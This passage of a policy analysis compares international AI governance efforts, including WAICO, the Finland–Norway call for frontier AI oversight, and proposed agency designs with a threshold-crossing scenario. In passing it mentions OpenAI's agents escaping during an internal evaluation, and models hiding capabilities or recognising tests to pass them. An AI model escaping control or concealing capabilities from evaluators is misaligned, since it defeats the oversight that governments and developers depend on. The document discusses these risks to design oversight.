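### Eleven activities, none of them safety oversight

Safety is among WAICO's aims. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three aims: more international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

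WAICO's planned work is much less balanced. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, described what the organization would do once it began operating, and the table sorts those activities by purpose.

| Purpose | Activities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training, joint research | 4 |
| Industry and access | Matching suppliers with users, spreading AI through the economy, industrial cooperation, open-source development | 4 |
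| Global governance | Supporting the UN, carrying out its digital compact and development goals, seeking fairer global rules | 3 |
| Safety oversight | None | 0 |

RCC also mentions two functions that are not in the table, harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together. The first could include safety, for example through a common method of testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it could just as easily cover file formats. The second is mainly commercial. On a generous count, one activity in thirteen might be safety oversight.

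Such a count is crude because it depends on how finely the drafters divided the work. One power to inspect laboratories would matter more than all eight development activities. But WAICO's announced functions include no power to test a model, verify what a developer has done or require a government to report an incident. CCTV calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording allows for constraints that members consider necessary, though they have not announced any.

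WAICO therefore has a dual mandate only in its aims. It does no policing, so it avoids the IAEA's conflict between promoting a technology and policing it. Unlike the IAEA, it also does not require members to make safety promises or accept checks in return for help.

WAICO could make a later safety agency harder to set up. If a country can already get training and open models through WAICO without inspections, it has less reason to accept inspections in return for the same things elsewhere. The size of this effect depends on what WAICO delivers.

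### Training places and a first summit

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. It would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian states, and equip 30 countries with an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. These details come from an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, but other outlets also report the training places and the centres.

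The promises are China's own, so the other members have no evident say in how it keeps them. If China divided the training places equally among the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference in Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, but hardly any in Indonesia. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes the places as training and seminar opportunities, so some may last only a few days.

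Members want more than training. According to Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. China can readily supply models because several of its developers publish their model weights. It has much less computing capacity to spare, partly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy or make. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

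WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November 2026. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of its officials claimed that some other members liked the idea. The official argued that AI has civilian and military uses, and that ethics, technical progress and deployment should not hold each other back. Such a department might advise governments on how to use AI, but it would need further powers to examine a developer's models.

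Another Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticised sanctions for widening the gap between countries. He also urged governments to deal with military AI, blaming its use by the United States and Israel for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

The UN's panel and Global Dialogue both leave out military AI, so a forum willing to discuss it could be useful. However, WAICO does not look like a promising place to restrict it, since neither Russia nor China supported the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

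### A seat for excluded countries

António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's requests, and Tokayev thought it could become a leading institution for AI.

Guterres had a good point about many of the members, such as Laos, Lesotho and Togo, which did not take part in the agreements at Bletchley or Seoul. But WAICO's largest members had already taken part in international work on AI. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa had endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, and Kenya signed at Bletchley and belongs to the network of institutes. The UN's Global Dialogue had also offered every UN member a seat earlier that month. Unlike the Dialogue, WAICO has a Council that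 can make decisions and a staff to carry them out.

Caixin Global's summary reports that Guterres also called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. He did not suggest that WAICO would be enough, and these standards would go well beyond the activities China has announced.

### A channel for Chinese standards

A commentary in The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real choice or lead them to adopt Chinese standards by default.

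The second could happen if, for example, a health ministry sent its engineers on a Chinese course and then built a clinic system on a free Chinese model. Its staff would learn to test and maintain that model, and its lawyers would base the rules for buying software on the model's documentation. If another supplier offered a better system five years later, switching would be expensive because the ministry would have to retrain people and rewrite rules, even though nobody had forced it to adopt a Chinese standard.

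American companies gain influence in the same way when a government builds its services on their models. A Chinese open-weight model creates less dependence in one respect, because its developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on the government's own computers. Anthropic's 18-day shutdown in June 2026 showed that advantage clearly. The government would still depend on the developer for new versions, and the model might include political censorship the government did not want.

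CCTV also states that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, and Kenya's place in the network of institutes is an early example. WAICO is too new for anyone to know whose standards its members will follow. The lack of G7 and EU members shows how little those governments trust the project, but it is poor evidence of what the Secretariat will do.

The more serious gap for safety is how little of the technology WAICO's members control. Even rules as strict as State C's or D's in the earlier worked example would cover only China's tenth of the world's computing capacity and the small amounts in other member states. Oversight of China's developers would be worth having, because Chinese models are among the strongest open-weight systems. But China could already supervise its own companies without a treaty with other members such as Laos and Togo, and the agreement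 does not make it answer to them for how well it does so.

The members could still use WAICO to examine the models they receive. Many are likely to run Chinese open-weight systems in public services, and they can test those without the developer's permission. A working group could check safeguards in Amharic, Urdu and Portuguese, much as the network of institutes did in ten languages, and publish the results. China would then have a reason to fix any faults, since it wants governments to choose its models. Nobody appears to have proposed this at the first summit. Such testing would also come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

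### China's invitation to the United States

In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. He wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, shortly before Donald Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. He argued that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post* and mentions no American response.

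The United States is unlikely to accept. Its delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI nine months earlier, and it promotes Pax Silica partly to keep China out of its supply chains for chips. American membership would not expose either country's laboratories to inspection. China therefore gave up little by making the offer, and the United States would give up little by joining except its opposition to a Chinese-led body.

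In September the two governments also agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI, which The Business Times regards as a pragmatic attempt to limit the dangers of their technological rivalry. WAICO's other members are not part of the dialogue.

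## Proposals for an international agency to oversee frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, three of WAICO's founding members, signed a call by Finland and Norway for governments to explore a body that could help verify what frontier developers do. Its job would be very different from WAICO's. The United States and China did not sign.

### The call by Finland and Norway

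In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
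- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The wording about the institution is cautious. A body that enables verification might only develop methods and train inspectors, while each government inspects its own developers. Convening states also does not give the body authority to make decisions for them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a compulsory testing system.

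The signatories also want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". But they specify access only to science, expertise and evaluation, so poorer countries would get help evaluating models but no promise of models or computing power. This kind of development work conflicts least with safety, but governments that rank capacity building first will probably ask for more.

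Twenty-two people signed the call at its launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, two are African and none is Latin American. Only five of the ten members of the network of AI institutes took part (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries a day later. In October, Gabriela Ramos, the former OECD chief of staff, referred in IPS Journal to Finland, Norway and more than 20 others, though she may have been counting signatures rather than countries. By any of these counts, about one in nine UN members supports the call.

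Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa evidently see no conflict between WAICO and an oversight body. This is some evidence against the worry that WAICO's help will make its members less interested in oversight. But signing a call is easy, and none of the three has yet had to admit an AI inspector.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could already enforce their laws, including those against computer attacks, and make developers liable. This would probably be faster, but it would do little about Chinese developers and would give other countries no say. Governments could also take these steps while negotiating a world agreement.

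The two initiators differ over where to begin. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hopes that the G7 and the G20 will take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. DCNews, a Romanian news site, reports both remarks, citing Politico. The two leaders differ more over the venue than the kind of body, since Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

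The G20 is the more useful of Støre's two groups for this purpose because it includes both the United States and China, while the G7 excludes China. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to make AI a priority. But the G20 works by consensus, so the American government could block there what it has already rejected at the UN. Most of the 118 countries that took part in none of the earlier AI initiatives would also be excluded.

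France, which had not signed in September, organised its own declaration on 9 November. About 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, including the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met by video. The resulting Paris call asks for independent evaluation of advanced models, common rules for reporting incidents, and ways to shut models down. Six states signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab 48. The other five states had also signed in September. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties.

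### The Security Council and the two leading powers

As president of the UN Security Council, France had also called a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

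The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

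Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Ramos answers that governments should decide what an international body needs to do and then give it the experts and the budget. Even with these resources, the body will lack the understanding Kratsios considers necessary if American companies and their government withhold access to unreleased models.

Developing countries had other complaints. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that a few technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Ramos criticises the Council for inviting the heads of the companies and only one outside expert, Yoshua Bengio, which meant that the only speakers from the Global South were governments on the Council. Many Council members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The Council is also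 a poor place to seek equal influence, because five of its 15 members have a veto.

The invited speakers proposed measures short of a new agency. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for standards for measuring capabilities and for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. All three supported incident reporting, as did the signatories of the September and Paris calls, so it looks like the easiest function to agree on.

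The United States and China have begun working on AI safety bilaterally. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington four days later. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The two governments could cover most frontier development, like States A and B in the earlier worked example. But a bilateral channel would not entitle Kenya to be told if an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank.

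In May 2026, OpenAI supported an international body led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In June, Altman told the G7 that countries needed an international forum with globally accepted testing standards, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) records. He also said that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", which would not encourage China to join. China has suggested that the United States join WAICO. Under each proposal, one power would therefore join a body led by the other, although the American-led version comes from a company, not the US government.

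### One agency or several

In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI decided against immediately recommending an agency. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, instead favoured a small office within the UN Secretariat to connect existing efforts. The body thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The incidents of 2026 have made it easier to argue that this condition has been met, but whether the risks are serious enough remains a political judgement.

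Researchers have published designs that range from a set of separate institutions to a single organisation with very wide powers. Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions. Christoph would put nearly all of it in an International AI Governance Organization. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* uses the same name for a much narrower body. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes exchanging access for rules on extreme risks. Ramos focuses on the technical staff.

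| Design | Main job | Who decides | Help for poorer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Assessment, oversight, access and research in four institutions | Left open | Models, training and infrastructure from a separate institution |
| Christoph | Stop unauthorised development, coordinate research, distribute benefits | States, companies and civil society, with weighted votes | A Global Equity Fund |
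| Bayer | Prevent catastrophes | States, companies, researchers and civil society | None in the founding mandate |
| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks, voluntary cooperation on technical matters | States, negotiating through the UN | Open models, shared computing and finance |
| Ramos, in IPS Journal | Standards, risk registries and emergency response | Governments, with an independent technical body | Cooperation with other agencies |

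Ho and colleagues describe four institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a Frontier AI Collaborative that distributes technology, and an AI Safety Project that gives leading researchers computing power and access to models. Membership in the governance organisation could be a condition for receiving technology from the Collaborative. This would preserve the bargain of a dual mandate while keeping inspection and distribution in separate organisations. Ho and colleagues warn that the Safety Project might not get enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are needed most.

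Christoph's proposed organisation would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at intellectual tasks across many fields. In its assembly, states with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, a middle group 50 and the rest 25, while companies and civil society would share 200. If five UN members were in the top group, 30 in the middle and the other 158 at the bottom, the top five would hold only 8% of the 6,150 base votes. Christoph adds further votes for technological contributions and for population, so the actual balance would depend on how many of these there were.

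He also wants to stop any member or coalition from casting more than 40% of the votes, but important decisions need two-thirds. Read literally, the cap would make those decisions impossible, because the states that vote for a proposal are a coalition. A cap on single members would make more sense.

The moratorium's scope has a similar problem. One of Christoph's technical thresholds for AGI is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or a little under 10²³ computing operations. OpenAI used more than three times as much to train GPT-3 in 2020. Stauffacher's binding rules would begin between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times higher, and would apply only to models that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Inspectors could watch a few dozen such models much more closely than the very many that Christoph's threshold would cover.

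Christoph would require a system to follow its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios before release, so a single failure would disqualify it. Passing would prove less than it seems to, because a system that fails once in 5,000 uses would still have about a 14% chance of passing, and a higher chance if it could recognise the tests. With a million uses a day, that system would fail about 200 times daily.

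Christoph relies on the Security Council to support action against states that break the rules, so the American and Chinese vetoes are again a problem. Member states would pay 70% of the core budget, and the rest would come from partnerships with companies and from investments. Inspectors would then depend partly on money from the industry they inspect. He expects the whole organisation to take five to seven years to build.

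The body Bayer proposes would deal only with catastrophic risks. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation because states disagree too much about them. Its rapid-response team and scientific crisis board could convene within hours. States could veto its founding standards but not the technical enforcement of those standards, so a government could not protect its own company case by case.

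Bayer proposes enforcement through the application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses a model on the developer's computers. The organisation would register the APIs of high-risk models and could revoke access keys. This is attractive because it needs no army, sanctions or Security Council vote, but it works only where a model is accessed through a registered API. It would not stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights, as Bayer partly acknowledges, and it would not have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own evaluation.

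Bayer and Stauffacher disagree about what would persuade states to join an international AI agency. Bayer expects a narrow mandate to attract governments with very different values. Stauffacher also wants a narrow core, covering loss of control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, but he thinks most countries will refuse to join without access to the technology. Assistance substantially increased participation in environmental treaties, which supports his view. Neither argument gives the United States and China, which already have the technology, much reason to join.

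Stauffacher models his proposal on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left other banking rules to each country. For AI, states would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and keep full control over matters such as data and content. He would ask the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold and the Global Dialogue to host the negotiations. But the mandates of both bodies exclude military AI, which is part of his proposed core, and the Dialogue has only one session left, so governments would first have to extend those mandates.

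Ramos is more concerned about the officials who would take part than about the body's mandate. Bank supervisors cooperate well in the Basel Committee because they have roughly the same job at home, but AI has no equivalent group of officials. She proposes an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, with its consensus-minus-one rule. She would also borrow the principle of functional equivalence, under which countries may use different laws if the results are comparable. That could suit the United States and China, whose legal systems have little in common. The voting rule would help less, because a country under review needs only one ally to block a report.

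### What benefit-sharing would cost

Ho and colleagues compare their Collaborative to Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. An AI body could negotiate cheaper access to AI models in the same way. It could also pay for training, build computing capacity or give governments money. The costs of these options differ greatly, as the table illustrates with invented but plausible prices for the 118 countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives in the UN's count.

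| Benefit for each of 118 countries | Total cost | Could it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| A year's training for 20 AI evaluators, at $50,000 each | $118 million | Hardly |
| A model on the supplier's computers for 10,000 public employees, at $20 a month each | $283 million a year | Somewhat, but the supplier can monitor use and end it |
| 1,000 advanced chips, at $40,000 each including the building | $4.7 billion | Yes, because users can run or alter any model whose weights they have |
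| A grant of $25 million | $3 billion | It depends on what the country buys |

The last row shows what the UN's proposed fund could pay if it received the $3 billion that António Guterres hopes for. The fund had no named donors at the Bridgetown summit. The advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and governments then asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity building.

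With $3 billion, the fund could pay for the training and hosted models in the table for about seven years. It could not buy even one set of the chips, which would also need electricity and, after a few years, replacement. The cheaper options are therefore also the safer ones. But 20 evaluators and chatbot subscriptions would not give a country the AI industry that many governments want.

Grants of chips would at least be easy to combine with oversight. A centre with 1,000 chips is about the size at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, so the fund could insist on one from the start. A regional centre with 2,000 chips, shared by ten neighbouring countries, would cost a fifth as much as separate centres, but the countries would have to agree on who uses the chips and when.

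Stauffacher argues that most countries would gain more from adapting open models to their languages, laws and farming than from training their own. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers have published its weights, training data and methods. He wants development banks to fund such models as public infrastructure.

Open models are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations, and therefore came under Stauffacher's rules, could be matched two years later with only about a ninth as many. A development bank could then pay for an open model as capable as one the treaty had restricted. Stauffacher accepts that the threshold needs regular review, but a review would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

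Ho and colleagues identify another conflict, which is that some of the most valuable technology a Collaborative could share would be protective but could also help attackers. For example, an attacker could use a system that finds and repairs flaws in a power grid's software to find those flaws first. Governments are already bargaining over such access. In June 2026 the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly for cyber defence, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The Global South has no part in choosing those partners. A scheme run through alliances can limit how many users have dangerous tools, but it will leave countries outside it with weaker defences against the same attacks.

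Who pays also affects who controls the benefits. Christoph's Global Equity Fund would get 40% of its money from development banks and the rest from rich countries and companies. Much of the banks' money already goes to electricity, health and schools in the countries the fund would help, so part of the fund might be existing aid relabelled. The Montreal Protocol's donors promised contributions on top of other aid, and an AI fund would need a similar rule.

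### A model crosses a threshold

None of the proposals describes how the institution would handle a single dangerous model from beginning to end. Suppose a treaty sets a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and an American company finds that its new model can do this 30 days before the planned release. The company must tell the US government within a day, and the government must tell the international body by day 3. The body may then order the company to postpone the release, but any timeline after day 3 is a guess.

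| | Universal council | Small expert board | Universal assembly with a technical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told on day 3 | All 190 member governments | 12 specialists and their staff | The technical arm, while governments get a warning without details |
| Who decides | The council, by two-thirds | The board, by majority | The technical arm, under rules the assembly adopted earlier |
| Likely decision | Day 45 or later | Day 14 | Day 14 |
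| Main cause of delay | Diplomats wait for instructions | Testers wait for access | The danger is one the rules do not cover |
| Where a veto arises | 64 states vote against, or Washington refuses | Washington refuses | Members block the rules beforehand, or Washington refuses |

In the universal council, every government learns at the same time that a company in California has a model able to break into protected networks. Some will strengthen their defences, and others may try to steal the model. Most have no specialists to judge the company's test results, so they ask for an independent test, and the council must agree on who will run it. The council might not reach the 127 votes needed for an order until two weeks after the release, when the order would have great legitimacy but could no longer prevent much.

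The expert board could test the model in a week if the company gave the board's staff access. The board's 12 members could meet the same evening and keep a secret more easily than a larger group. But Kenya's government might not hear of the danger until after the board had decided to allow the release, even though Kenyan banks could be among the victims. If most of the members had worked for the leading developers, as the best-qualified people usually have, other countries would have reason to doubt their independence.

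With a separate technical arm, the assembly does the slow political work first. It might spend two years agreeing that any model above the threshold must wait 60 days while its developer adds safeguards. It could require separate majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does, or reserve seats for the leading AI states on a committee that drafts the rules. Once the rules exist, the technical arm only has to establish whether the model is above the threshold. This resembles Bayer's idea of allowing vetoes over standards but not over enforcement. Of the three designs, this one is best for a danger that members have foreseen. But if the model turned out to be extraordinarily good at manipulating voters, and no rule covered that, the assembly would be as slow as the universal council.

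Christoph's emergency procedure is meant for such surprises. The chair of his organisation's council and at least two deputies could order an immediate shutdown, and the full council would review the order within 48 hours. That is quick enough, but it would let as few as three officials switch off a product that thousands of businesses rely on. A government that "totally rejects" global control is very unlikely to grant them that power.

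The default outcome when the body reaches no decision may matter more than the voting rule. If a company may release its model unless the body objects, every delay helps the company. A rule requiring permission first could let a third of the council keep a harmless and useful model off the market for months. A middle option is an automatic pause that ends after 60 days unless members renew it. Like the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the pause would take effect without a new vote, and the US government would at least know the longest delay it was accepting.

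All three designs also depend on the company to report its own result. A developer racing its rivals may run easier tests, or the model may hide what it can do. The two halves of Stauffacher's threshold could help if the treaty used them separately. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and inspectors may be able to confirm the amount from its data centre. Crossing the computing threshold could oblige the developer to notify the technical arm and admit testers during training, months before anyone knew whether the finished model was dangerous. Testers would then also be present during internal evaluations, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.
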